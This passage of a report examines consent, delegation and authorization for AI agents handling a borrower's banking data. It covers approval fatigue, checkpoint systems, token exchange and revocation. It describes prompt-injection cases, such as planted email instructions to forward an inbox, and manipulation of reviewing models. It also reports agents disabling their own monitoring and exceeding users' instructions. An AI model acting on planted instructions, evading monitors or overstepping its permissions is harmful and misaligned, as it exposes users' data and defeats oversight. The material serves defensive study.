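The July draft has two useful safeguards. Its preferred method is for the agent to propose a list of concrete permissions and the server to narrow it, because the same proposal and policy must then give the same result each time. It also requires the approval screen to show the permissions themselves, since they may not match the stated goal.

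The second safeguard would help the borrower catch a misreading of her instruction. Her permission to pay up to 5,000 rupees for a valuation "if a lender requires one" could mean 5,000 in total or 5,000 for each lender, which would allow 15,000 with three lenders. If the screen showed only her own sentence, she would probably read it as she had meant it and approve. If it said "up to 5,000 rupees for each lender, with no overall limit", she could correct it.

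## Who approves, people or agents on their behalf

A clear approval screen helps the borrower only if she reads it, because services will enforce the permission she approves whether or not she understood it. People skipped reading permission requests long before AI agents existed, and agents can make far more requests than earlier software did.

### Whether people read what they approve

In 2012, Android phones listed an app's permissions on a screen before installing it. That year, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory for *Android Permissions*. In the laboratory, 17% looked at the permissions while installing an app, and 42% did not know that permissions existed, according to a presentation by co-author Egelman (2012).

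Phones have since moved towards asking for permission when an app first needs it. Websites were slower to change. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that popular services such as Zoom and Dropbox still asked Google users to accept or refuse all requested permissions at once.

Researchers surveyed 432 Google users about OAuth access, then had 214 of them install a browser extension that listed the applications connected to their accounts. Of the 143 people with at least one such application, 33% could not remember authorizing at least one of those they were asked about, and 49% had not known that at least one of them had access to their Google data. Among 95 people who had earlier said they had given no application access or were not sure, 52 had given it.

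People who forget an approval may still have understood it when they gave it, but several participants had trusted an application simply because the request came through Google. One wrote, "It must be okay since it partnered with Google." A bank's approval screen could likewise lead people to trust an unfamiliar assistant because they trust the bank.

People understand a request better when someone directs their attention to it. *OAuthHub* (2026), which presents a system that filters data on a user's device before an application receives it, includes a survey of 100 people in the US. Between 91% and 97% understood that ordinary OAuth requests from Zoom, Uber and the note-taking app Notability would give full access to the data concerned. More than 40% said they would probably refuse. When the Zoom request covered only Zoom meetings, the share likely to refuse it fell from 42.5% to 12%. However,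 the survey quizzed people about the access before asking for a decision, and none of them was in the middle of a task they wanted to finish, so they had reason to stop and think about the wording.

People usually agree even when they don't understand what they are agreeing to. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. The parents saw the app's privacy policy in one of six designs and took a six-question quiz, which they needed five correct answers to pass. Three of the designs let parents consent whatever their score, and 97.3% of those who failed under these designs consented. The most successful design followed the policy with a timed slide summary, but only 41.7% of the parents who saw it passed at the first attempt, which was not significantly better than with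 plain text. The parents had little at stake, but they also had a quiz to make them concentrate, which a bank's customer does not.

*(Mis-)Informed Consent* (2026) examines finance apps and people with limited literacy, and reports that only two participants could read, understand and explain an English-only privacy policy. Permission requests typically appear while a helper is setting up the phone, so the owner doesn't see them or make the decision. The helper already approves on the owner's behalf, though the app's records would show the owner's consent.

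### Account Aggregator customers

Research on Account Aggregator customers has focused on awareness and satisfaction. CGAP, a financial-inclusion organisation housed at the World Bank, surveyed about 2,000 Indian smartphone users around the end of 2023. CGAP's *Trust and Awareness Will Be Key for Open Finance Adoption in India* reports that only 12% had heard of the aggregators or recognised a description of them. Of those unwilling to use one, 73% disliked involving a third party, although the third party is there to protect them.

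A second survey, of 1,860 people in late 2024, was more encouraging. CGAP's *Convenience Drives Rapid Adoption of Account Aggregators in India* reports that 85% of those who had shared data through an aggregator for a loan application called the experience good or very good. But only 3% of the sample had done so, so the 85% comes from a few dozen people. A borrower can also be pleased with a quick application without knowing how long the lender may use her statements.

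State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, is one of the network's most active members. Rediff's *SBI MD* (2025) reports that Ashwini Kumar Tewari, one of the bank's managing directors, complained at an event on December 10, 2025, that customers give a single consent covering loans, wealth management and account opening without reading the terms. "Nobody understands the fine print," he said. He urged the industry to build its own safeguards before the authorities responded with a ban, as they had with real-money gaming.

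Sahamati replied two days later with its *Official Statement on the Account Aggregator Consent Mechanism* (2025), which welcomes his remarks, defends the framework as built around consent, and promises to discuss his feedback in its governance forums to introduce more guardrails. The statement offers no evidence that customers understand what they approve.

Tewari gave no figures either, and he described one consent covering everything, which conflicts with Sahamati's rule that each consent may have only one purpose. Some lenders may be ignoring the rule, or customers who approve several artefacts in one sitting may think they gave a single consent. His broader complaint is easier to accept because it fits the studies of Android, Google and privacy policies. In a dispute, a signed artefact would be good evidence that the borrower had approved 15 days' use of her statements, but no evidence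 that she had noticed how long the approval lasted.

### How agents multiply the requests

Suppose the borrower's assistant works across her mail, calendar and bank, and asks her to approve 200 actions a day. If she spends ten seconds on each, approvals take her about 33 minutes a day. Ten seconds is enough to check an amount and a payee, but not to find out who the payee is. If she spends two seconds clicking yes each time, she finishes in under seven minutes.

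AI agents can generate requests for approval faster than anyone could answer them. In a hypothetical example from South's white paper, a marketing analyst tells an agent to move her advertising budget to wherever it attracts the most clicks. The agent may then make hundreds of calls within seconds to pause campaigns, change bids and transfer funds. The paper warns that people who face so many prompts will start approving them by reflex, so adding prompts can reduce security.

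The best evidence so far comes from coding agents, which have asked users to approve individual commands for some time and whose developers have counted the responses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

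Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI had a second AI model take over the user's job of reviewing requests from its coding agent, Codex. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewing model approved 713 of those and refused seven. At ten seconds per request, a person would have needed two hours to find the same seven, and might understandably have stopped checking.

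Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also used the results to promote its automated alternative. Even so, the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

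Tired users also stop the prompts by granting more access. As of June, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as one allowing any Python program. OpenAI noticed a "sizable minority" of its own staff doing the same in Codex. A system that prompts users too often can therefore lead them to grant wider permissions than one that prompts them less.

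### When an assistant gives the consent

Both companies now let an AI model answer many of these prompts. In August, Anthropic made this the default for Claude Code on several plans. The reviewing model decides whether to allow each action, within limits the user or her employer has already set. FDX describes a larger step it calls the "agent as consent manager". Unlike India's registered consent managers, this agent makes the decisions itself and need not be independent of anyone.

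In FDX's example, a customer connects her bank account to a budgeting app and tells her AI assistant to keep it connected. Twelve months later the consent is due for renewal, and the assistant approves it without asking her. Six months after that, the app requests access to her investment accounts for a new feature, and the assistant approves that too, based on the information it has about her financial goals. Three years after her original instruction, she has not received any consent prompts.

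An assistant has advantages over the customer in approving requests. It can read every term of every request, compare the terms with what she asked for, and refuse where she would have clicked yes. It could also manage old connections. In the study by Balash and colleagues, 79% of the people with connected applications rarely or never reviewed them. An assistant's decisions should be compared with the approvals people actually give, which are often poor.

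Anthropic's experiment gives this some support. Its reviewing model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and it did as well late in a session as at the start. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed. But recognising a command that deletes files is different from judging whether a budgeting app needs to see someone's investments. Neither company has published a test of agents making that kind of consent decision.

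These models also sometimes misjudge what a user has agreed to, which is a particular problem for this job. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude Code had gone beyond its instructions, the reviewing model missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. An assistant that manages consents has to make the same judgement every time, often from an instruction that is years old.

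A company that wants the data can also manipulate the assistant, because it writes the request and can choose wording that tends to persuade a particular AI model. Wording that works on one customer's assistant will probably work on every assistant that uses the same model. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewing model into approving commands. After Anthropic strengthened its own model against attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research, 7% of those attacks still succeeded. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower, but an attacker can keep trying.

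An expiry date is meant to give the customer a chance to notice a connection she has forgotten. She loses that chance when an assistant handles renewals for her, even if it judges well. If it renews everything she has not told it to drop, a forgotten app can keep its access for as long as the assistant runs.

### What the law allows

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that relies on consent must be able to prove that the person gave it. But Ma and colleagues point out that the regulation is mainly concerned with proving that people consented, not with verifying that they understood. The parents who failed the quiz and agreed anyway would look much the same in a company's records as those who passed.

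An assistant's approval is harder to fit into the law. The GDPR defines consent as a specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, given through a statement or a clear affirmative action. India's data protection law uses similar words and lets people give consent through a registered consent manager, but the person still decides and the manager passes the decision on.

Much probably depends on what she told the assistant. If she said, "Let this app read my current account for as long as I use it", a renewal carries out her specific choice. If she said only "keep it connected", she never indicated that she wanted to share her investments, and the budgeting app would have trouble showing that anyone had told her about the new purpose. Courts may see it differently. FDX lists as unresolved whether an agent counts as a user, a service provider or a separate actor. It is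 also unsure whether consent law written for single-purpose requests started by a human applies to an agent acting alone.

*The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from the UK regulators' forum DRCF, says that existing law continues to apply and that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's duty to comply. It also says that data protection law requires human supervision where a system's decisions could have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. This requirement protects a borrower whose application is rejected by a lender's software, but it does not settle whether her own AI assistant may consent for her.

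In the EU, customers must log in at their bank every 180 days to renew an application's access. An assistant could do this only with the customer's credentials, and the bank would mistake it for the customer. In the UK, customers reconfirm access in the application, which avoids this problem.

### When to ask a person

One compromise is to ask for approval only on consequential steps. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company's own coding agents go ahead with low-risk everyday actions and stop for review before riskier ones. South suggests that an unusual request trigger a prompt on the user's phone while the agent waits. The DRCF wants clear thresholds for seeking human approval, and says one could be the point at which an agent needs payment details. If ten of the borrower's 200 daily requests were consequential, she could review them in ten minutes at a minute each.

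People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts, though many may prefer a different approach. But reducing the number of prompts would not be enough, since Anthropic's testers caught only about one in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Important prompts also need to look different from routine ones and state what could go wrong. A threshold applied to each step separately can also miss a gradual expansion of access, such as when an app requests one more month of statements every week.

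Standing rules avoid most of the prompts. The borrower might decide once that lenders may see at most six months of statements and that nobody may see her contacts, and software would apply those rules to every request. South describes similar limits on budgets, kinds of data and the rate of requests. But people write loose rules when they are in a hurry, as Claude Code's users did. Ready-made rules would help if someone with no stake in the data wrote them.

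A stricter arrangement lets the assistant refuse or narrow access but never widen it. Codex already works somewhat like this. OpenAI's documentation calls the reviewing model "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it cannot enlarge the area in which the agent may write files or turn on network access. For consents, let *P* be everything the customer has approved, including the data, the recipient, the purpose and the end date. The assistant may accept a new permission *P′* only if

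*P′ ⊆ P*

so that *P′* allows nothing that *P* did not. A request for fewer months passes this test. A new purpose, an extra recipient or a later end date fails it, even if the data stays the same.

The three approaches would treat the customer's budgeting app differently:

| Event | Ask about consequential steps | Standing rule: current account only, until the end of 2027 | Refuse or narrow only |
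|---|---|---|---|
| The app asks to renew the same access for a year | The assistant probably decides | The assistant approves, up to the end of 2027 | The customer decides |
| The app asks for investment accounts | The customer decides, if the software rates the step as consequential | The assistant refuses | The assistant refuses or asks the customer |
| The customer has not used the app for six months | The assistant can disconnect it | The assistant can disconnect it | The assistant can disconnect it |

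The last approach is the safest starting point because its errors are easier to repair. If the assistant wrongly refuses a request, the customer loses some time or a service but can approve the request later, whereas she cannot recall data released by a mistaken approval. A refusal can still do harm, for instance if she misses a loan deadline, so the assistant should tell her what it has refused.

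The test also requires permissions that software can compare. The fixed codes and dates in UK consent records and Indian consent artefacts are easier to compare than OAuth scopes.

Asking the customer about every renewal would bring back some of the fatigue. She could combine this approach with a standing rule that sets an end date in advance, and review all her connections once a year from a list that the assistant prepares. Customers would probably welcome the yearly review, since 95% of participants in the study by Balash and colleagues wanted a reminder at least once a year to review their connected applications after seeing them.

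None of these limits works if the assistant can press the approve button itself. If it controls a browser where the customer is logged in, it can accept any request, and the bank will record the approval as hers. Decisions reserved for her therefore need something like AP2's trusted surface, which the assistant cannot operate or reword. A fingerprint prompt on her phone would work, as long as the bank writes the text.

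## Misuse of a valid permission

The borrower's bank may carry out a request she would have refused, even if she read the whole approval screen and approved exactly the permission she wanted. The bank checks the token to see whether its holder may make the request, but it can't tell from those checks whether the borrower wants the request made now.

This gap seldom mattered with earlier software, because a budgeting app kept doing the same thing until its developer released a new version. An AI agent chooses its next call based on what it has just read, so its behaviour can change between two requests made with the same token. Suresh and Gao argue in *AgentCap* (2026) that agents merge the choice of action with the decision about whether they have authority to take it, which security systems normally keep separate. Agents can misjudge their authority even without an attacker. ABC News' *OpenAI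 says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents read routine coding instructions as wider permission than anyone had meant.

### Following a stranger's instructions

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a user who asks her agent to carry out a to-do list that a colleague emailed to her. The list involves summarizing her recent emails and posting the summary to her Slack account. One of those emails contains planted instructions to forward her inbox to an outsider. The agent forwards the inbox and then posts the summary. The mail service received a valid token and the user got her summary, so neither has an obvious reason to investigate.

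The agent could not ignore every instruction in an e-mail, because the to-do list also consisted of instructions in an e-mail. Zhou and Zhang suggest deciding in advance what each source may influence. A trusted directory may supply the address of someone the user has already allowed the agent to contact. An instruction in a document to copy in someone else would widen that permission, which a document has no authority to do.

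Newer models resist planted instructions better than older ones, but not perfectly. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites results from the Gray Swan IPI Arena, where all 13 leading models complied with some of 272,000 attacks, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even at the lowest rate, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Harmless apart, harmful together

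Suppose the borrower's assistant may read her bank statements and send e-mail so that it can contact lenders. A thief who hijacks the assistant can make it e-mail him six months of her statements without exceeding either permission. Neither permission alone would allow this. Neither the bank nor the mail service can spot the combination, because each sees only its own part.

The same problem can arise without an attacker. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* gives the example of a company's agent that has permission to read customer records and to write to a marketing platform. If the agent copies the records to the platform, it uses customers' data in a way they never explicitly agreed to.

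Banning such combinations would often prevent the agent from doing its job. The borrower may well want her assistant to read her statements and e-mail her income to a lender. That message differs from a theft only in its recipient and contents, and a mail scope does not restrict either.

### Allowed requests that add up to too much

In FDX's example, an agent fetches a full transaction history every five minutes, or 288 times a day, when one daily update would be enough. An hourly limit like the one in India's Account Aggregator system would stop this, but it would also block an agent that a customer had asked to watch her account for fraud. FDX would like banks to adjust their controls to the agent's behaviour and to what the customer delegated, but calls this an unsolved problem.

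Several agents can also exceed a limit together even if each stays within its own. Zhou and Zhang imagine a user who authorizes the purchase of one item. Her agent passes the job to two purchasing agents, each of which may buy one, and she ends up with two. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record of how many purchases remain, and the system must check and reserve the last one in a single step so that only one agent can claim it. A payment cap shared between agents needs the same kind of record.

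Retries can cause the same excess. If a shop's server does not reply, the agent cannot tell whether its order went through. Conventional software sends the same identifier with every attempt at an order, so the shop can recognise a duplicate. An agent may instead split the order or try a different tool, and the new attempt has a different identifier. The system should count the item as possibly bought until someone finds out what happened to the original order.

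### The ceiling on damage

A narrow permission may not prevent any of these failures, but it limits the harm they can do. An agent that cannot send messages outside a company cannot e-mail the company's documents to a thief, even if it reads instructions to do so.

Muruaga makes this ceiling explicit by rating each resource from 0 to 1 for the damage its misuse could do, and giving each session a damage budget. The agent can reach a resource *r* within its permission only if

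*blast(r) ≤ β<sub>max</sub> − β<sub>consumed</sub>*

where *blast(r)* is the resource's rating, *β<sub>max</sub>* is the budget and *β<sub>consumed</sub>* is the amount already used. Suppose a company rates its customer database at 0.6 and its mailing list at 0.3, and sets a budget of 0.8. A hijacked agent could use either one but not both, because whichever it used first would leave too little for the other. The ceiling is only as good as the ratings, which people have to assign.

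An agent can still do serious harm without exceeding its permissions. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns an organisation's written policy into checks on an agent's calls. In its simulated banking tasks, the checks stopped every attack that the benchmark counts, but planted instructions still diverted payments to payees already known to the system. In a travel task, the written policy did not forbid an agent from e-mailing the user's passport and card numbers to an address she had named in her request, and the agent did so.

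### Checks at the moment of action

Because each service sees only part of an agent's work, several research teams place a checkpoint between the agent and all its tools. Ordinary code examines every call just before the call runs. The AI model can propose a call but cannot change the result of the check.

The simplest checks apply to a call's arguments, such as an amount or a recipient. In Progent, the system by Shi and colleagues, each rule specifies a tool and the argument values the agent may use. For the e-mail summary, one rule would allow Slack messages only to the user's own account. The checkpoint blocks any call that no rule allows.

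An AI model drafts these rules from the user's task and revises them as the agent learns more. Planted text could influence the revisions, so a logic solver compares the old and new rules. Revisions that narrow the rules take effect at once, while those that widen them need approval. In the tests, only 6% of revisions needed approval.

AgentCap, Suresh and Gao's system, also tracks where an argument came from. A rule for the borrower's valuation fee, adapted from their banking policy, might look like this:

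```
grant pay_valuation {
  action: write
  resource: "bank_account/transfers"
  intent: [pay_valuer]
  trust: >= 0.8
  requires: [read_lender_terms]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [recipient]
}
```

Before paying, the assistant must state the purpose listed under `intent` and already hold permission to read the lender's terms. It then receives a credential that works for one call within 30 seconds. The stated purpose is weak protection because the assistant supplies it. The last line protects better because it requires the recipient's name to be supported by a trusted source, such as the borrower's own instruction.

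A fraudster whose name appears only on a web page would fail that test. An honest valuer whom the assistant had found online would fail it too, so the borrower or her lender would have to supply the name. The check therefore works best when someone the borrower trusts can supply the important details. PAUTH, which makes a similar check at each service, also has to ask the user when it cannot verify a detail.

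Checks on arguments do not by themselves catch harmful combinations, so Muruaga's system also keeps a history of each session. Let *H* be the kinds of action the agent has already taken and *X* the set of forbidden pairs. The checkpoint allows an action of kind *t* only if

*{h, t} ∉ X* for every *h* in *H*

If reading confidential documents and sending outside mail are a forbidden pair, an agent can do either one but not both. The agent might try to get around this rule by copying the documents to a file and sending the file through an internal channel, so the system can also forbid longer sequences of actions.

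A user whose task needs both actions can exempt the pair from the restriction before the session starts. The borrower would have to do this to let her assistant e-mail her income to lenders, and the restriction would then no longer protect her statements. The history also resets each session, so an agent could read the documents in one session and send them in the next.

AgentCap uses history differently, by keeping a trust score *t* for each agent. The score starts at 0.8 and changes after each call:

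- After a refused or suspicious call, it falls to *0.7t*.
- After a normal call, it rises to *t + 0.01(1 − t)*.

One refusal at the start would reduce the score to 0.56. The banking policy requires 0.8 for payments, so the agent could not pay anyone until it had made 79 normal calls. Three refusals in a row would cut it off from all its tools. This is useful against a hijacked agent that keeps testing the limits. But a hostile web page could also disable an agent by provoking three refusals.

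These checks apply only to calls that pass through the checkpoint. Progent does not cover agents that click on a screen, and the version that users can add without changing the agent's code misses tools built into the agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that intercepts a browser's web requests, which addresses part of this gap. They also point out that a tool may start forwarding data to another company without changing its name or inputs, so the checkpoint needs an up-to-date description of what each tool does.

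### What the tests found

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that PAUTH's benchmark adapted, and on another benchmark, InjecAgent. AgentDojo had 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked cases, and InjecAgent had 1,054 attacked cases. They wrote the AgentDojo rules from descriptions of the tools and tasks, and did not change them once testing began. The table includes a separate AgentDojo test of Progent by Shi and colleagues, with the task-completion figures from *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026).

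| System, model and benchmark | Successful attacks without checks | Successful attacks with checks | Change in tasks completed when not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap, GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.6% | 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.2% | 0% | −7.2 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.2% | 8.6% | −11.7 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 12.0% | 0% | −5.9 points |
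| Progent, GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | −3.1 points |

These are large reductions in successful attacks. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against AgentCap aimed only to change what the agent wrote, so there was no harmful call to block. Others used an argument that the rules did not protect or a source that the rules did not mark as untrusted. The researchers ran each AgentCap test only once, so small differences between the rows may be due to chance.

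Progent's figures are based on the assumption that the user approves every request to widen the rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each request to widen them, no attack succeeded. But that reviewer was security-conscious, unlike many of the people in the studies of approval screens.

How researchers set up a system can change how it compares with others. When Suresh and Gao ran Progent with automatically generated rules, it completed 68.0% of unattacked tasks, compared with 78.4% for AgentCap. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports 76.3% for Progent. Muruaga gave Progent hand-written rules and found that it performed about as well as his own system on attacked tasks.

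Muruaga's main security test used 609 cases from AgentDojo. In each case, the test software inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate call, as though the attacker already controlled the AI model, so the results did not depend on whether the model fell for an attack. The checks reduced the success rate of data theft from 75–100%, depending on the kind of task, to zero. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as altering a scheduled payment.

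Eighteen attacks succeeded despite the checks. Fourteen used the same kind of action as the user's task, such as adding a false calendar event when the task involved changing a calendar. The other four succeeded because nobody had forbidden combining reading and deleting.

In Muruaga's tests on InjecAgent, a full list of forbidden pairs blocked all 544 data-theft cases, but 39.9% succeeded when he removed a single pair. Even with the full list, 60.4% of the 510 direct-harm attacks succeeded, because they needed only one permitted action. Muruaga leaves these attacks to checks on arguments, so a good checkpoint would need to check both pairs and arguments.

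The checks take very little time. AgentCap's typical check took less than 0.2 milliseconds, and 99% of Muruaga's took no more than 0.24 milliseconds on an otherwise idle computer. The bigger drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. Across 949 attacked cases, Muruaga's strict settings reduced task completion by 13.9 percentage points. The reduction was only 8.6 points when a simulated person approved high-impact actions, but in practice those approvals would take up someone's time.

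Using an AI model to judge each call can interfere more with legitimate work. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a small model acting as the judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 out of 949, but only by intervening in 78% of the agent's calls. On office tasks, where no attack had succeeded even without the judge, it cut task success from 26.4% to 16.3%.

Better-targeted checks can help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that short, fixed checks on arguments and database records raised task success by blocking errors the agent could not have undone. A bank could similarly check that a transfer names an existing account before sending the money.

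All these results come from simulated tasks, and Muruaga reports no data from real deployments. The researchers were also able to study the tools before writing their rules, which is harder when an agent encounters a new service every day.

### Access an agent gains along the way

Checks on the original permissions may not cover access that an agent acquires while it works. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to spend 20 dollars on one isolated cloud computer with read-only access. The agent pays the right company the right amount, but the purchase includes an administrator credential and access to outside networks. The purchase passes every payment check, even though it gives the agent far more access than its user intended.

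A spending limit would not help if the resource were free. For example, an agent allowed one helper could sign up for four free ones under different names. A refund does not solve the problem either, because the credential can stay active after the money is returned.

Zhu and Wang propose putting each new resource in quarantine, where the agent cannot use it. Software then gets information from the provider about what the resource can actually do, and compares that with the task's limits and everything the agent already holds. If the resource is acceptable, the agent receives a reference instead of the credential itself, and uses it to make requests through a checkpoint. If information is missing, the resource stays in quarantine.

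The test of the design covered 18 cases in which agents used MCP to request containers (isolated environments for running software). Both legitimate requests succeeded, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorized attempt to start a container. The test is too small to show how the design would perform in ordinary use. The design also depends on providers reporting truthfully what they have supplied, and on every new resource passing through quarantine. It would fail if a provider gave a credential directly to the agent.

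The borrower could face the same problem if a lender's website gave her assistant an account that let it accept loan offers as well as view them. Her permissions at the bank would not cover that account, so withdrawing them would not close it.

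## Passing on, revoking and recording permission

The borrower needs only a few seconds to withdraw her assistant's permission to read her statements. By then the assistant may have passed the permission to other agents and sent copies of the statements to other companies. Her bank can refuse the next request, but it may not know who else has a token or a copy. If she disputes what happened, she will need several companies' records, which may be hard to match.

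### Exchanging one token for another

Suppose the assistant starts a helper agent to work out the borrower's monthly income. It could give the helper a copy of its own access token, but the helper would then be able to make payments too, and the bank could not tell the two agents apart. An OAuth extension called Token Exchange avoids this:

1. The assistant sends the authorization server its own token and a second token that identifies the helper.
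2. It names the service the helper will call and the scopes the helper needs.
3. The server checks both tokens and applies its own rules about who may act for whom.
4. If the rules allow the request, the server issues a new token for the helper.

The new token might contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "borrower",
  "aud": "https://accounts.her-bank.example",
  "scope": "statements.read",
  "exp": 1796634300,
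  "act": {
    "sub": "income-helper",
    "act": {"sub": "loan-assistant"}
  }
}
```

Here `sub` names the person and `act` names the agent acting for her. The outer agent is using the token now, and the inner one passed the permission on. Under the standard, the account service bases its decision on the borrower and the helper. It treats earlier agents in the chain as information only, though their names help anyone who reads the log later.

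The `act` field is optional. If the server leaves it out, the bank receives a token for the borrower with no sign that a helper is using it.

### Narrowing at every step

A permission should never grow as it passes from one agent to the next. If *P<sub>0</sub>* is everything the borrower approved, *P<sub>1</sub>* is what the helper receives and *P<sub>2</sub>* is what the helper gives to another agent, then

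*P<sub>2</sub> ⊆ P<sub>1</sub> ⊆ P<sub>0</sub>*

The helper's token does not permit payments, so no agent further along the chain can use a permission from the helper to make one. Token Exchange does not guarantee this, because it leaves the decision to the authorization server's rules.

Some credentials have the rule built in. In their survey, Zhou and Zhang describe a system called CAPMAS that uses macaroons, tokens to which any holder can add a limit. The bank starts with a secret key *k* and an identifier *id*, and each added limit *c<sub>i</sub>* produces a new code:

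*s<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(k, id)*

*s<sub>i</sub> = HMAC(s<sub>i−1</sub>, c<sub>i</sub>)*

HMAC combines a key with a message to produce a short code that can't feasibly be used to recover the key. The assistant adds a limit such as "statements only" and gives the helper the identifier, the list of limits and the latest code. The helper can add another limit by using that code as the next key. It can't remove the assistant's limits because it would need an earlier code, which it never received. The bank has the original key, *k*, so it can recalculate the codes and check that the request meets every limit.

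The narrowing rule preserves a sensible limit only if someone set one at the start. In another system in the survey, software chooses an agent's scopes by how closely their meaning matches the task. If it chooses badly, the agent starts with too much access, and narrowing does not correct that.

The rule also applies to each agent separately, so ten agents that may each pay 5,000 rupees could together spend 50,000 unless the bank keeps a shared total.

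### Working out permissions from a graph

A token records a permission as it stood when the server issued it. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue that nested tokens are cumbersome for long chains and cannot adapt when circumstances change. They propose storing current permissions in a graph of links between people, agents and resources, which software would check at every request. Their design extends OpenFGA, an open-source program that decides who may access what by following such links.

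In their main example, a developer called Alice asks a Planner agent to work on a web project, and Planner passes the reading to an agent called DocReader. In simplified form, the links are:

```
Alice            may view          project folder
Alice            delegates to      Planner   (until 23:59:59)
Planner          delegates to      DocReader
DocReader        has a session in  web department
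project folder   belongs to        web department
```

When DocReader tries to open a design document in the folder, the software works out two sets. *D* contains every agent it can reach from a person who may view the folder by following delegations that are still valid. *S* contains every agent with an active session in the web department or in a larger unit that includes it. If *H* is the set of people who could already view the folder, everyone who may now view it is

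*H ∪ (D ∩ S)*

Adding agents therefore doesn't change people's own access, and an agent must pass both tests. DocReader passes because its chain leads back to Alice and its session is in the right department.

A delegation can also be limited to some resources, depend on a condition such as the region, or expire at a set time. It may require several people's approval, which would suit a joint bank account. A depth limit controls how many times the permission can be passed on, so a depth of one would let the borrower's assistant use a helper but stop the helper from recruiting another.

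Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever the system admits an agent, some person has the same access, an unbroken chain of valid delegations runs from that person to the agent, and there is an active session in the right place. The proof assumes that the existing access rules meet several conditions, including that the system treats people and agents as separate types. It shows that the agent's authority came from a person, but not that Alice wanted the particular action.

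Suppose the design document contains planted instructions to push the project's code to production. DocReader cannot carry them out because its delegation covers only reading. If the code needs changing, Planner delegates that job to a separate coding agent. This separation is useful but has two weak points. The core rules use the same delegation links for viewing and editing, so if Alice can edit the folder, DocReader could too unless a condition on its link prevents it. DocReader might also repeat the planted instructions in its summary and lead Planner to delegate the harmful job.

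Most checks are fast. The largest test was modelled on Google Drive and had 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 links. The median check took 6.8 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 without agents, but a minority were much slower, which raised the mean to 2.2 times its level without agents. The data were synthetic, and no chain extended more than two steps beyond the first agent.

The design also assumes a central service that every agent can reach and every party trusts. A company can run one for its own staff, but the borrower's bank, her lender and a valuer share no such service, so they still have to pass permissions to each other in a token or a signed record.

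### The third hop

Data can reach companies that the original permission doesn't cover. In what FDX calls the third-hop problem, bank data goes to a tool such as an MCP server, then to the agent, and then to the company that runs the agent's AI model. FDX gives the example of a financial app whose agent fetches a customer's transactions and sends them to a cloud-hosted model to be categorized. The app has an agreement with the bank, but the model provider is not a registered recipient under it.

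Narrower tokens do not solve this, because the model provider receives the transactions in the text that the agent sends to the model and never requests them from the bank. Zhou and Zhang treat this disclosure as a separate decision, since permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it.

Companies have used subcontractors to process data for decades, and a contract can bind a model provider like any other subcontractor. But some agents rely on sending data to an outside model, and several companies may be involved. FDX's July slides divide an AI product into four layers, each of which can come from a different company: the model, the software that runs it, the tools and the app. Financial data may end up in conversation logs, transaction databases or a memory store, and a company may use it to train a model.

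The best remedy is to send the model less data. FDX suggests that the app ask the model to categorise a merchant code without sending the customer's transactions. For the home loan, ordinary code could add up the borrower's salary payments and send the model only the monthly total. This is harder for a question like "is anything odd in my spending?", which the model cannot answer without seeing the payments. Running the model on the borrower's phone or the app's own servers would avoid sharing the data with another company, and FDX considers both options increasingly practical.

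Respondents to FDX's inquiry also proposed attaching information about these transfers to the data and telling customers about them. This would help the borrower find the companies that have her statements, but only if each company reported its transfers accurately.

### Four meanings of revocation

A button marked "revoke" could promise her any of four things:

| What she may expect | In the home-loan task | Who has to act |
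|---|---|---|
| No further access | The bank refuses the next request for statements | The bank, or its authorization server |
| No further work | The helper stops, and a scheduled e-mail to a lender does not go out | The agent operator and every service with a pending action |
| Deletion of data already received | The statements disappear from the assistant's memory and the model provider's logs | Every company with a copy |
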